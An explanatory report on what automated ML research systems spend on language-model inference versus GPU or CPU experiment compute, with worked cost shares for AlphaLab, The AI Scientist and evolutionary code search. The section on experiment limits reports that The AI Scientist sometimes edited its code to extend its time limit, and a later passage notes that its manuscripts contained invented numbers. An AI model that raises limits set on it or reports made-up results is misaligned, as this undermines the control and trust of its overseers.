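# What automated machine-learning research systems cost: language-model inference versus experiment compute

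## The two parts of the bill and how they are measured

An automated machine-learning research system is a program that uses one or more large language models to do some or all of a machine-learning researcher's work. It proposes a change to a model or a training method, writes code to test the change, runs the test, reads the result and chooses what to try next. Some systems tune a single training script, while others start from a broad topic and produce a paper.

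Whoever runs an automated research system pays for two kinds of computation. The first, *researcher inference*, runs the language model that does the research. Companies usually sell it by the token (a word or a piece of one) through an application programming interface (API). The second, *experiment compute*, runs the experiments and consists mostly of hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run neural networks. In published figures, the split between the two ranges from nearly all inference to nearly all experiment compute. Some of this variation reflects real differences between kinds of research, and some comes from differences in how costs are counted.

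### Which step costs what

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to track how much AI research is done by AI systems. It divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging the code), running them, and analysing the results. An automated system repeats these stages many times.

AlphaLab, which Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built at Morgan Stanley, has an unusually explicit version of the loop. A language-model agent, the Strategist, reads the results so far and writes specifications for new experiments. Other agents, the Workers, turn each specification into code, test it locally and submit it to a GPU cluster. When the job ends, a Worker extracts the metrics and writes a debrief, which the Strategist reads before proposing the next round. A failed experiment goes back to a Worker for repair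 at most twice. An ordinary Python program does the scheduling and makes no language-model calls.

Proposing, coding, repairing and analysing use researcher inference, and running uses experiment compute. This split is approximate, because a Worker's local test may occupy a GPU before the real run starts, and an agent that monitors a training job uses tokens with each check. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a run in which the training log stopped updating at 12:57. Over the next eight hours the agent checked the log at least six times, found it unchanged, and kept waiting for a job that had crashed.

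### The inference share

Let R be the cost of researcher inference and E the cost of experiment compute, both in dollars. The inference share is

$$\text{inference share} = \frac{R}{R+E}$$

ResearchGym is a benchmark of five tasks, each built from the code of a 2025 conference paper with the paper's own method removed. An agent must invent its own method and beat the remaining baselines, using a single GPU. Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that running the whole benchmark costs a little over $300 in API credits, plus about $360 for time on an A100, a data-centre GPU. API credits are therefore 300 / (300 + 360), or about 45%, of the total.

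Even this estimate is uncertain, because it comes without an hourly GPU rate and the reader has to guess how it was calculated. The main runs were limited to $10 and 12 hours each, and the extended runs to $20 and 24 hours. Three runs on each of the five tasks at the larger limits would come to exactly $300 and 360 hours, which would put the A100 at $1 an hour. If the $360 instead covers fifteen 12-hour runs, the rate is $2. The first reading would also mean that the 45% describes the limits the designers set rather than what the agents actually spent. Runs often left API money unspent, and the designers think this was probably because training jobs took up so much of the time.

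Costs also vary between repeated runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed 30-fold. An estimate of either part's share of the bill therefore needs wide error bars if it comes from a single run, whichever accounting method is used.

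### Accounting choices that move the share

The table below starts from the ResearchGym estimate and changes one assumption at a time, keeping the research the same in every row. The altered figures are illustrations, and the reasons for them follow.

| Assumption changed | Researcher inference | Experiment compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $360 | 45% |
| No discount for cached tokens | about $1,600 | $360 | 82% |
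| Inference at half the API price | $150 | $360 | 29% |
| GPU-hours at twice the price | $300 | $720 | 29% |
| Only half the GPU time counts as used | $300 | $180 | 63% |
| GPU counted as free | $300 | $0 | 100% |

**Cached tokens.** An agent works in rounds, and in each round it sends the model the entire conversation so far. A long run therefore processes the same text again and again. Providers keep the processed form of text they have recently seen and charge much less to read it back. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives the billing rule for one request:

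$$\text{cost} = r_{\text{input}}(P-K) + r_{\text{cache}}K + r_{\text{output}}O$$

P is the number of input tokens, K is the number of input tokens read from the cache, O is the number of output tokens, and each r is a price per token. According to *Context Has a Price* (2026), cached input costs 2.5–10% of the ordinary input price, and output costs five to six times the ordinary input price. Cache reads made up 94–98% of input tokens in the paper's own agent runs and 95.6% in an outside collection of 8,058 coding sessions.

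Those proportions greatly affect what a research agent's inference costs. In ResearchGym, $10 bought about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens. If 95% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the ordinary input price, and output was priced at five times ordinary input, the run cost as much as 7.8 million ordinary input tokens: 2 million for fresh input, 3.8 million for cached input and 2 million for output. Without the cache discount, it would have cost as much as 42 million. Multiplying a published token count by the list price can therefore overstate the cost of researcher inference about fivefold. The $1,600 in the second row of the table comes from this kind of calculation.

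Measured savings are of the same order. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut API bills by 41–80% over 500 agent sessions, and in the case covered by *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), it cut a bill of $77,059 by 88.6%. Even at the lower price, cache reads add up because the agent's whole history is billed again at every step. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that as the context grew longer, cache reads rose from 13% to 53% of total cost in one set of agent runs and from 30% to 73% in another.

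**API price and own cost.** An API price includes the provider's margin. A company that runs its own model pays for machines instead, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculates that cost per token. A server with eight B300 GPUs costs $1.013 million to buy and operate over five years, or about $0.38 a minute. That is roughly $6.30 per million tokens if the server generates 1,000 tokens a second, and 63 cents if it generates 10,000.

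The cost per token of dedicated hardware depends heavily on how busy the hardware is kept. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, dedicated hardware used by a single developer cost more per token than the cached API because one person could not use its full capacity. An outside research group can treat the API price as its true cost. For an AI developer running its own model at high volume, the API price probably overstates the cost of the computing, by a margin that outsiders cannot see. GPU rental rates also include a profit margin, so anyone who removes profit from one side of the ratio should also remove it from the other.

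**The price of a GPU-hour.** *AIProver* (2026), a paper on a system that turns mathematical research into machine-checkable proofs, used a shared cluster that charges in service units rather than dollars. The dollar figure therefore uses Amazon's list price of $6.88 an hour for an H100, the generation after the A100. Someone with a long contract or a cheaper supplier would pay far less.

AIProver also shows why costs should not be sorted by the unit they are measured in. Its GPUs ran the open-weight language model that did the proving, so those GPU-hours are researcher inference rather than experiment compute.

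**Reserved and used time.** AIProver's accounts charge each locally served system for a full reservation, two GPUs for three days, although the agents took different lengths of time. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports 803 hours for 24 research runs on one A100 each, and warns that this is elapsed time. It includes periods when the agent was making model calls and the GPU may have had nothing to do. Counting all of it as experiment compute gives the highest defensible figure for E. Counting only busy hours gives a lower one, though somebody still had to pay for the idle chip. (Comparisons that hold the hardware fixed, further on, give worked cases.)

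Hogan and colleagues put the cost of an AlphaLab campaign at $150–200 in API calls, leaving out the four H100 GPUs it used for about 40 hours. If only the API calls are counted, inference is 100% of the cost. Including the 160 GPU-hours at an assumed $2.50 each would add $400 and lower inference's share to about 30%. At Amazon's list price, the share would be about 12–15%. Leaving out hardware changes the share more than any other accounting choice, and it is easy to miss because a university or bank that already owns its GPUs isn't billed for using them.

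**Failed runs and missing records.** Failed experiments can raise either inference's or experiment compute's share of the bill. A crash in the first minute wastes the tokens used to write the code but hardly any GPU time, while a job that hangs overnight wastes mostly GPU time. A tally of only successful experiments leaves out these costs, and failures are common. With GPT-5.2 as its model, AlphaLab lost 38% of its experiments in one domain, largely because of changes in a software library.

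For some systems, only one of the two costs is well recorded. *MatHarness* (2026), from computational materials science, accounts for all 191 of its system's simulation runs, about 970 GPU-hours, but nobody kept a central count of tokens. The system's developers estimated from the price of single calls that the language models cost at most some tens of dollars. That estimate is enough to show that simulation made up most of the bill, but too rough to give a precise percentage.

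**Human labour.** The inference share doesn't count human labour, but people can still change it. A researcher who picks the hypotheses lowers the share by doing work that a more autonomous system would do with tokens. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used around 2,400 GPU-hours and, by a rough estimate, tens of millions of tokens. A person also supervised it for one to two hours a day during active phases. That could amount to 70–140 hours, which at a researcher's wage might well have cost as much as the GPUs. To account for labour, Chan and colleagues propose separately measuring the share of all research spending, including wages, that goes on compute.

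From here on, cost shares are based on API prices after cache discounts for researcher inference and on rental rates for GPU-hours, regardless of who owns the hardware. They include failed runs where the source counts them and exclude labour. Cases where only reserved GPU time is available are noted in the text.

### When the experiment is itself a language model

Much machine-learning research now studies language models by calling them. An automated research system might test a new prompt on a thousand questions, or have one model grade another's answers. These calls are billed the same way as the calls the system makes for its own reasoning, sometimes by the same provider.

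*CADAQUES* (2026), a framework for automated discovery on a budget, draws a useful distinction between the cost of deciding what to evaluate and the cost of evaluating it. In this report, model calls that form part of the experiment count as experiment compute. A call belongs to the experiment if it would still be necessary with a human doing the research.

The convention matters most in cases like *Glite ARF* (Philippov, Katunin and colleagues, 2026), which used a framework of the same name to run up to twelve coding agents in parallel and build a predictor of how hard English words are for learners. The project's outside costs were $498.31, of which $449.69 was language-model API spending. The API money went on the experiments, which included asking a model to rate words so that the ratings could serve as inputs to the predictor. The agents that wrote and ran the code worked under flat-rate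 subscriptions, and the total excludes their tokens. Under the convention, the whole $498.31 is experiment compute and researcher inference is unknown. The inference share therefore can't be calculated from these figures, even though 90% of the recorded spending went on language-model APIs.

Other projects track the two separately. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), agents build tests for other models. Each agent gets $100 for its own inference and a separate $100 for the model calls it makes while developing the test. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports both parts after the fact. Its researcher agent rewrites a program that prompts a second language model for strategies in games of cooperation. Each round of the researcher's work takes 50,000–100,000 tokens of context, while each evaluation of the program takes 5,000–10,000. Researcher inference was the larger cost even though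 the experiments consisted mainly of model calls.

### Why the split matters

A university group can buy tokens from one company and rent GPUs from another, so inference and experiments compete only for its money. An AI developer with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers want. Running too few AI researchers leaves experiments badly chosen or their code unready, while running too many produces ideas faster than the remaining chips can test them.

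Existing systems already run into the second problem. In the ten-week project above, about 90% of the elapsed time was spent on training or waiting in the queue, and the agent was active for the remaining tenth. Faster or more numerous agents could have shortened only that tenth, unless they had also chosen better experiments. More of both inputs does not guarantee progress either. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours, and most of the runs made no further progress.

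Chan and colleagues want AI companies to track how they divide their computing among training, experiments, internal inference (which includes coding and research agents) and service to customers. A shift towards internal inference, especially relative to customer use, could mean that AI is taking over more of the research. They measure these shares in computing operations. The dollar shares in published papers approximate them only roughly, because a dollar of API tokens and a dollar of GPU rental may not buy the same amount of computation. The best division for a developer depends on how well extra inference can replace extra experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Published cost figures do not measure this directly.

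## Costs reported by systems that write whole papers

An end-to-end pipeline starts with a research topic and returns a finished paper. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at several universities. In 2024 Sakana AI announced that the system could produce a machine-learning paper for about $15. That price covers language-model inference but not experiment compute.

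### Where the tokens and GPU time go

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the system, which starts from a template, a small working program that a person has prepared. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes.

A language model first proposes changes to the template and refines them over several rounds. It then searches a database of academic papers and drops ideas that look too similar to existing work. These steps use tokens but no GPU time.

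Aider, an open-source coding assistant that runs on a language model, then plans up to five experiments and edits the template for each one. If a program crashes or runs too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, it takes notes and revises the plan. The experiment phase is the only one that needs a GPU, and it also uses many tokens.

To write the paper, Aider fills in a conference template section by section. It searches the literature for up to 20 rounds, cuts repetition and fixes formatting errors. GPT-4o then reviews the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each review costs 25 to 50 cents.

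Lu and colleagues attribute most of the cost to API calls for coding and writing. They describe the cost of reviews and experiments as negligible.

### Whether the $15 includes GPU time

Lu and colleagues ran the system with four language models on each of three templates, for a total of twelve runs. Each run began with about fifty ideas and took around 12 hours on a server with eight H100s, or about 96 GPU-hours. The reported cost of a run was about $300 with GPT-4o, $250 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, $120 with Llama 3.1 405B and $10 with DeepSeek Coder.

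The DeepSeek runs show that these totals leave out GPU costs. If $10 had paid for 96 GPU-hours, an H100 would have cost about 10 cents an hour, with nothing left for tokens. The totals probably leave out the cost of reviews as well. One DeepSeek run produced 36 papers, and reviewing them would have cost $9–18.

The table below adds the cost of the GPUs for the whole time the server was reserved, at $2.50 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for AlphaLab. Each row combines a model's three runs.

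| Model | API cost | Completed papers | API cost per paper | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $900 | 45 | $20 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $750 | 83 | $9 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $360 | 72 | $5 | 33% |
| DeepSeek Coder | $30 | 90 | $0.33 | 4% |
| All four | $2,040 | 290 | $7 | 41% |

Counted this way, the server cost more than the tokens. But the full reservation overstates what the experiments needed. Lu and colleagues say they did not use the H100s heavily and that cheaper GPUs would probably have taken about as long. On a card that rents for 50 cents an hour, the GPU time for a run would cost $48, and the inference share with Sonnet would rise from 51% to 84%. The cost of the experiments becomes negligible only if the hardware is cheaper still, or if the count includes only the minutes when a GPU was busy.

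All four models worked from the same templates and used about the same GPU time, so the spread in inference share, from 4% to 56%, comes almost entirely from what the tokens cost. A low inference share can therefore reflect a cheap model rather than large experiments. On the language-modelling template, the automated reviewer gave papers by DeepSeek, the cheap model, an average of 3.21 out of 10, against 4.05 for Sonnet's.

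GPT-4o's papers cost the most partly because many of its ideas used tokens and GPU time without yielding a paper. The model completed experiments for 69 ideas but produced only 45 papers, largely because it often failed to write valid LaTeX, the typesetting code that most machine-learning papers use.

### How the design limits experiment costs

A later account of the system appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. In it, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, give the time limits for two versions. The template version allows up to five experiments of at most 7,200 seconds each:

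$$5 \times 7{,}200 \text{ s} = 36{,}000 \text{ s} = 10 \text{ hours}$$

If each experiment uses one GPU, a paper needs at most 10 GPU-hours without retries, or $25 at the assumed rate. API calls cost another $10–15, so inference would be 29–38% of the total at that maximum. Retries could raise the maximum to 50 GPU-hours, or $125, but only if every attempt at every experiment ran for the full two hours. In practice, the 2024 runs reserved about two GPU-hours per idea.

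The newer version writes its own code without a template and searches through a tree of experiments, in which each node is one program and its results. To create a node, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code, and the system runs it. GPT-4o then inspects the plots, and OpenAI's o3 criticises the code. The system tries to repair some of the failed nodes and improve the best working ones. The search has four stages: getting a first version working, tuning it, running the main experiments, and testing what each component contributes.

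Each node may run for at most one hour. A longer version of the *Nature* article, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, lists how many nodes each stage could use when the system wrote papers for a conference workshop:

$$(21 + 12 + 12 + 12) \times 1 \text{ hour} = 57 \text{ hours}$$

With one GPU per node, the maximum is 57 GPU-hours, or about $143. The whole process also has a 15-hour limit, so using all 57 GPU-hours would take at least four GPUs running in parallel.

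Nodes can finish much sooner. In one example from Yamada and colleagues, a node in the main stage trained twelve small image classifiers in about 15 minutes altogether. If all 57 nodes took that long, the paper would need 14 GPU-hours, or about $36.

The *Nature* article gives no dollar cost for the tree-search version, and the $140 sometimes quoted for its workshop paper does not appear there. There is therefore no sound basis for calculating what share of the cost went to inference.

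In both versions, the designers kept experiments cheap by setting limits in advance. A project like the ten-week architecture study described earlier, which used around 2,400 GPU-hours, would exceed either limit. Lu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that, because of these savings, the system could not run enough experiments to fairly compare models of different sizes or running times, which often led to misleading conclusions. In some runs that hit the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making its experiment faster.

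### More nodes, higher scores

Yamada and colleagues also tested whether a larger search produces better papers. They allowed 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes across the last two stages and generated six papers at each setting. An automated reviewer scored every paper five times, and the average score rose with the number of nodes.

The improvement was modest, with all the averages between 3.2 and 4.0 on a scale of 1 to 10. The 30 scores at each setting also came from only six papers based on three ideas, so they provide less evidence than scores from 30 separate papers would. The reviewer is also imperfect. In a test on 2025 conference submissions, it accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected.

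More nodes increase both parts of the bill, because each one needs new code as well as a new run. Let F be the inference cost that does not depend on the number of nodes, mainly for ideas, writing and review. Let r be the inference cost per node, e the experiment cost per node and n the number of nodes. Then

$$\text{inference share} = \frac{F + nr}{F + n(r+e)}$$

Suppose that F is $10, r is 50 cents and e is 63 cents, the price of 15 minutes on an H100 at the assumed rate. The inference share is then 83% with 4 nodes and 57% with 32, and it approaches r/(r+e), or about 44%, as n grows further. These prices are only illustrative, but the share falls as n grows whenever F and e are above zero, because a longer search spreads the fixed cost of writing over more experiments.

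Every node added both code and GPU time, so the test can't show which of them improved the papers.

### An outside test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o. Their template trained a simple film recommender on a small public dataset, and they asked the system for ways to make recommenders use less energy. The system proposed ten ideas, and they added two. Five of the twelve failed because of coding errors the system could not fix, and the other seven became manuscripts.

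The whole exercise cost $42, or $6 per manuscript. Without the failures, it would have been closer to $3.50, the average cost per idea.

The $42 covers only OpenAI's API, not the computers. The omission matters little here because the recommender ran on a CPU. In one manuscript, training took just under two minutes. Sixty runs of that length, five for each idea, would have occupied the server for about two hours. Language-model inference therefore probably made up most of the total cost.

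Because these experiments are so cheap, waste is easy to miss. The first edit added an average of 529 characters to the template's 6,260 characters of code, but the fifth added an average of only 21. For two of the seven working ideas, the code did not change after the first edit, so the later experiments could add little. Repeating a two-minute run four times costs little, but the same repetition would be expensive with a two-hour GPU job.

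The $6 excludes human labour. Beel and colleagues spent five hours installing the system, 15 hours writing the template and about ten hours on seed ideas and checking the results. Without installation, the total is about 25 hours, or about 3.5 hours per manuscript. At $20 an hour, that labour would cost $500, about twelve times the API bill. A second batch on the same template would need less labour, since writing the template took the most time.

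Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and the system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. One manuscript claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

### The cost of revising a paper

*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports both a dollar cost and GPU time for a system that revises existing papers. The system starts with a paper and its code and revises them over five rounds. In each round, a scientist agent responds to a list of weaknesses by editing the code, running new experiments and rewriting the text. An AI reviewer then reads the new version without seeing the earlier ones and writes the next list.

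The test set was 30 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 25 rejected and five narrowly accepted. Revising a paper took about nine hours on one RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU, and cost about $65, mostly for the scientist agent's API calls. The full set required about $2,000 and 270 GPU-hours.

It is unclear whether the $65 includes the GPU. At an assumed rental price of $1–2 an hour, nine hours would cost $9–18. Inference would then be 78–88% of the total cost if the GPU is extra, or 72–86% if the $65 includes it, so a reasonable range is 72–88%.

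The true share could fall outside this range for two reasons. The nine hours are elapsed time, so the GPU was probably busy for less than that, which would raise the share. But 12 of the 30 papers were about language processing, and any paid model calls in their experiments would lower it.

Vats and colleagues kept their experiments small, as in The AI Scientist, by choosing only papers whose code could run on a single GPU or an ordinary processor. Each project also began with an idea and working code, so the $65 is not a 2026 figure for the same work as the $15.

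The spending mostly improved the papers' execution. AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only two of 18 concerning the novelty or importance of the idea. The average score from its own reviewer rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. The average from a separate automated reviewer from Stanford rose less, from 5.50 to 6.15. Both gains are somewhat inflated, because picking the highest of several noisy scores would raise the average even if the papers had not improved.

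Vats and colleagues also let the scientist agent revise without outside reviews, giving it the same general instruction in every round. It had the same tools, but the papers improved much less. Reviewing made up only a small part of the API bill, so a little spending on feedback seems to have made the rest more useful.

### From cost per paper to cost per good paper

The average cost per paper doesn't account for quality. On the scale used for the 2024 runs of The AI Scientist, an average accepted NeurIPS paper would have scored around 6. Only one of the twelve runs produced a paper that reached 6, although Lu and colleagues say a few papers passed the acceptance threshold. If "a few" means three, each passing paper cost $680 in API calls, or about $1,640 including the reserved GPUs. Each completed paper cost $7 in API calls, or $17 including the GPUs.

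The cost per passing paper also depends on which version of the automated reviewer scores the papers. Yamada and colleagues list what appear to be the same twelve runs, scored by a newer version. The highest score was 5, so no paper met the threshold of 6 and a cost per passing paper can't be calculated.

Human review was a stronger test of the tree-search version. The team submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 ICLR workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One manuscript scored 6.33 on average, above the typical acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three manuscripts met the main conference's standard.

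To produce those three manuscripts, the system generated 161 ideas, made 30 attempts at experiments and wrote 37 drafts, while people chose the most promising results at each stage. If every attempt had used its full allowance of nodes and time, the experiments would have taken 1,710 GPU-hours and cost about $4,300. The actual figures were probably far lower, because nodes can finish in minutes and some attempts failed early. Still, the cost of one successful paper should include all 30 attempts.

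Producing work that is later discarded adds to the total cost and can also change the share spent on inference. Extra ideas and drafts use only tokens, while extra experimental attempts use both tokens and GPU time. For one of the three submissions, the team chose from 24 drafts. Generating several drafts and choosing the best results in a higher inference share than submitting the first, even if the experiments are identical.

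Cost per paper is most useful for comparing models on the same template or estimating the price of another batch of similar work. Comparing different systems also requires the number of attempts, the GPU-hours and the scores from a common reviewer. The study by Vats and colleagues comes closest to providing this information, because its average covers all 30 papers, including those that did not improve. Two of the ten randomly chosen papers it describes individually ended with a lower score from the Stanford reviewer than they started with.

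## Costs of evolutionary code search

Evolutionary code search uses a language model to improve a program that can be scored automatically. In a standard test, the program must pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Nearly all the money goes to writing and running new programs, because the system doesn't have to review literature or write a paper.

Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2023 with FunSearch, which evolved single functions for problems in combinatorics and bin packing. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), evolves much larger programs. OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve are open-source systems built on the same idea.

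### How the search works

ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *SHINKAEVOLVE*, developed at Sakana AI, repeats five steps:

1. **Sample a parent.** The system picks a program from an archive of scored programs. It favours high scores and programs that have had few offspring. It also picks a few other programs as inspiration.
2. **Prompt the model.** A language model receives the code and scores and proposes an edit or a complete rewrite.
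3. **Filter the child.** The system compares the new program with existing ones. If they look very similar, a second model judges whether the difference matters, and the system drops near-copies without running them.
4. **Evaluate the child.** A fixed evaluator runs the program and returns a score, sometimes with written feedback.
5. **Update the archive.** The child joins the archive with its score and may become a parent later.

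Most systems lack the filter but share the other four steps. Many also divide the archive into "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange good programs, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

### The cost formula

Let N be the number of programs the model proposes, p the inference cost per proposal, f the fraction of proposals that reach the evaluator, and e the cost of one evaluation. The cost of a run is

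$$C = N(p + fe)$$

and the inference share is

$$\frac{Np}{N(p+fe)} = \frac{p}{p+fe}$$

N cancels out, so a longer search costs more but keeps the same split between inference and experiment compute. Paper-writing systems differ because writing the paper adds a fixed cost. Inference and experiment costs are equal when e = p/f.

The proposal cost p should include every model call the search makes, including retries, novelty judgements and progress summaries. The fraction f is often close to 1. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tests the CodeEvolve system on nine mathematical problems and analyses three in detail. In those three, more than 90% of the model's edits applied cleanly. Many of the resulting programs still failed when run, but they count towards f because they had reached the evaluator.

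### A break-even example

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public record of token use. It covers 121 runs of four search systems, using five language models on 16 mathematical and competitive-programming tasks. A typical run of 100 iterations made 134 model calls, produced about 100 programs, and used about 1.7 million prompt tokens and 535,000 completion tokens.

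Suppose prompt tokens cost $1 per million and completion tokens $10. The run then costs

$$1.7 \times \$1 + 0.535 \times \$10 = \$7.05$$

or about 7 cents a program. A GPU that rents for $2 an hour costs 3.3 cents a minute. If every program reaches the evaluator, experiments therefore become the larger part of the bill once an evaluation takes more than about 2.1 GPU-minutes. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, the break-even point is 1.7 minutes. A filter that stopped half the proposals would double either figure.

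Completion tokens account for $5.35, or 76%, of the run's $7.05 cost. Across all 121 runs, more than half of completion tokens were the models' internal reasoning. Input caching therefore matters less here than for research agents that carry a long conversation from step to step.

The 7 cents is for a typical run, and some runs cost much more. At the same prices, the whole collection averages 10 cents a program. Competitive-programming tasks average 12 cents and mathematical tasks 8 cents, partly because the programming tasks start from much longer programs, which the model has to read each time.

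The price of the model matters more than any of this. *FRUGALEVO* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists token prices from September 2026 for two pairs of models, each with one expensive and one cheap model. The table applies those prices to the typical run, assuming that every model uses the same number of tokens, that there is no cache discount and that a processor core costs 5 cents an hour.

| Model | Inference per program | Break-even on a $2 GPU | Break-even on one CPU core |
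|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.8 cents | 2.9 minutes | 118 minutes |
| Illustrative prices above | 7 cents | 2.1 minutes | 85 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8 cents | 69 seconds | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 cent | 18 seconds | 12 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.26 cents | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |

With the cheapest model, a program that runs for ten seconds on a GPU costs more to test than to generate. On a single CPU core, most evaluations in evolutionary code search cost less than generating the program, except with the cheapest models.

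### Where existing systems fall

Assumpção and colleagues report the API cost, elapsed time and number of CPUs for CodeEvolve's best run on each problem, but not the CPU cost. The table below adds that cost, again at 5 cents per core-hour. It counts every core for the whole run, including time spent waiting for the model.

| Problem | Model | API cost | CPU-hours reserved | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
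| 21 circles in a rectangle | Gemini 2.5 | $67.50 | 111 | 92% |
| 14 points in three dimensions | Gemini 2.5 | $54.40 | 262 | 81% |
| 26 circles in a square | Qwen3-Coder-30B | $6.20 | 64 | 66% |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Qwen3-Coder-30B | $23.10 | 540 | 46% |

The other five problems fall between these extremes. Inference cost more than compute on every problem except the last, where each program could run for up to six minutes. That search ran 500 rounds in 54 hours, or about 6.5 minutes a round, so the processors were probably busy most of the time. In the other runs, charging only for busy cores could raise inference's share of the cost considerably.

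These runs also support the 7-cent estimate. In the five best runs that used Gemini, the number of islands times the number of rounds was 1,000. If each island made one proposal per round, a proposal cost 5 to 8 cents. Qwen3-Coder, a smaller open-weight model, cost well under a cent per call on the 26-circle problem. It passed AlphaEvolve's score after roughly 900 calls and $6, whereas Gemini needed about 400 calls and $35.

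One of ShinkaEvolve's tasks required a lot of compute to score each proposal. Lange and colleagues used the system to improve the training of a mixture-of-experts model, a neural network that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks. They used it to search for a better penalty to stop the model from overusing some subnetworks and neglecting others. The system scored each proposal by training a model with 556 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens.

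Lange and colleagues describe the model in enough detail for a rough estimate of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 82 million active parameters, leaving out the embedding layers, that gives

$$6 \times (8.2 \times 10^7) \times (2.1 \times 10^9) \approx 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and small models of this kind might reach 10–40% of that. One evaluation would then take 43 minutes to about three hours and cost $1.40–5.70 at $2 an hour. At 7 cents a proposal, inference would be 1–5% of the total. The search used several strong commercial models, so its proposals may have cost more, but even at 30 cents each, inference would stay below 20% of the total.

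Because training took so much computation, Lange and colleagues ran this search for only 20 or 30 iterations (their text and their table of settings disagree). They then compared the winning penalty with the standard one by training larger models on about 29 billion tokens, at three strengths of each penalty. By the same rule of thumb, each larger model took about 69 times as much computation as one evaluation, so all six took as much as more than 400 evaluations. Checking the result therefore required at least ten times as much computation as finding it. The cost formula leaves this out because it covers only the search.

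Few published figures cover the total cost. Chen and colleagues set their budgets in language-model spending alone, although they acknowledge that running the evaluator also costs money. Assumpção and colleagues price only the API calls, but they report CPU counts and running times from which readers can estimate the rest. Lange and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of programs evaluated, which is a poor guide to cost unless the price of a proposal and an evaluation is known. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so Assumpção and colleagues could compare CodeEvolve only with its published scores.

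### When model calls do the evaluating

Some searches evolve programs that themselves call a language model, and those calls count as experiment compute.

In another ShinkaEvolve task, the evolved program coordinates several calls to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, to solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each evaluation covers 30 problems, repeats them three times and allows up to ten calls per problem:

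$$30 \times 3 \times 10 = 900 \text{ calls}$$

A 900-call evaluation costs more than a 7-cent proposal if each call costs more than about 0.008 cents. At an illustrative price of 40 cents per million output tokens, 0.008 cents buys about 200 tokens, and a worked solution to a competition problem is usually longer. Experiments therefore probably made up most of the cost of this search, even though the model under test was small.

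*M★* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves memory programs, which decide what an AI agent stores from past experience and how it looks things up later. GPT-5.3-Codex writes the programs, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini acts as the agent. Whenever the program changes, the agent has to process the past episodes again to build a new memory, then use that memory on validation tasks. These include questions about old conversations and multi-step household jobs in a simulator. Answers about health, law and finance also need grading against a detailed rubric.

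Pan and colleagues call evaluation "highly expensive" and limit the search to 20 iterations per benchmark. Each program must pass a set of checks before evaluation, and the coding agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair a program that fails the checks. The system also selects subsets of the data to make each evaluation smaller.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, the study of cooperation games described earlier, researcher inference was the larger cost because each evaluation needs few model calls. The model that writes the game-playing strategies typically produces only two or three versions per round. Each is a Python function that controls every player for 1,000 steps without further model calls, so repeating the game with different random seeds adds only processor time.

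The researcher agent, Claude Opus 4.6, can read all the source code of the best version so far, the game's code and the record of earlier attempts. This long context makes each proposal expensive. The agent keeps a change only if the score improves, a greedy rule that needs no archive of parents. In *M★*, the number of calls in an evaluation grows with the number of validation tasks, so a more thorough test requires more inference by the tested agent.

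The study also compared its researcher agent with GEPA, which improves only the prompt. Both methods had the same number of optimisation steps and a similar number of game evaluations. The researcher agent scored two to three times as high on one game and 20% higher on the other. The comparison holds experiments roughly constant but not researcher inference, so some of the advantage may come from using more tokens per proposal.

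### Ways to lower the bill

A search can cost less by proposing fewer programs, testing fewer of them, or spending less on each proposal or test. Lowering one of these costs often raises another.

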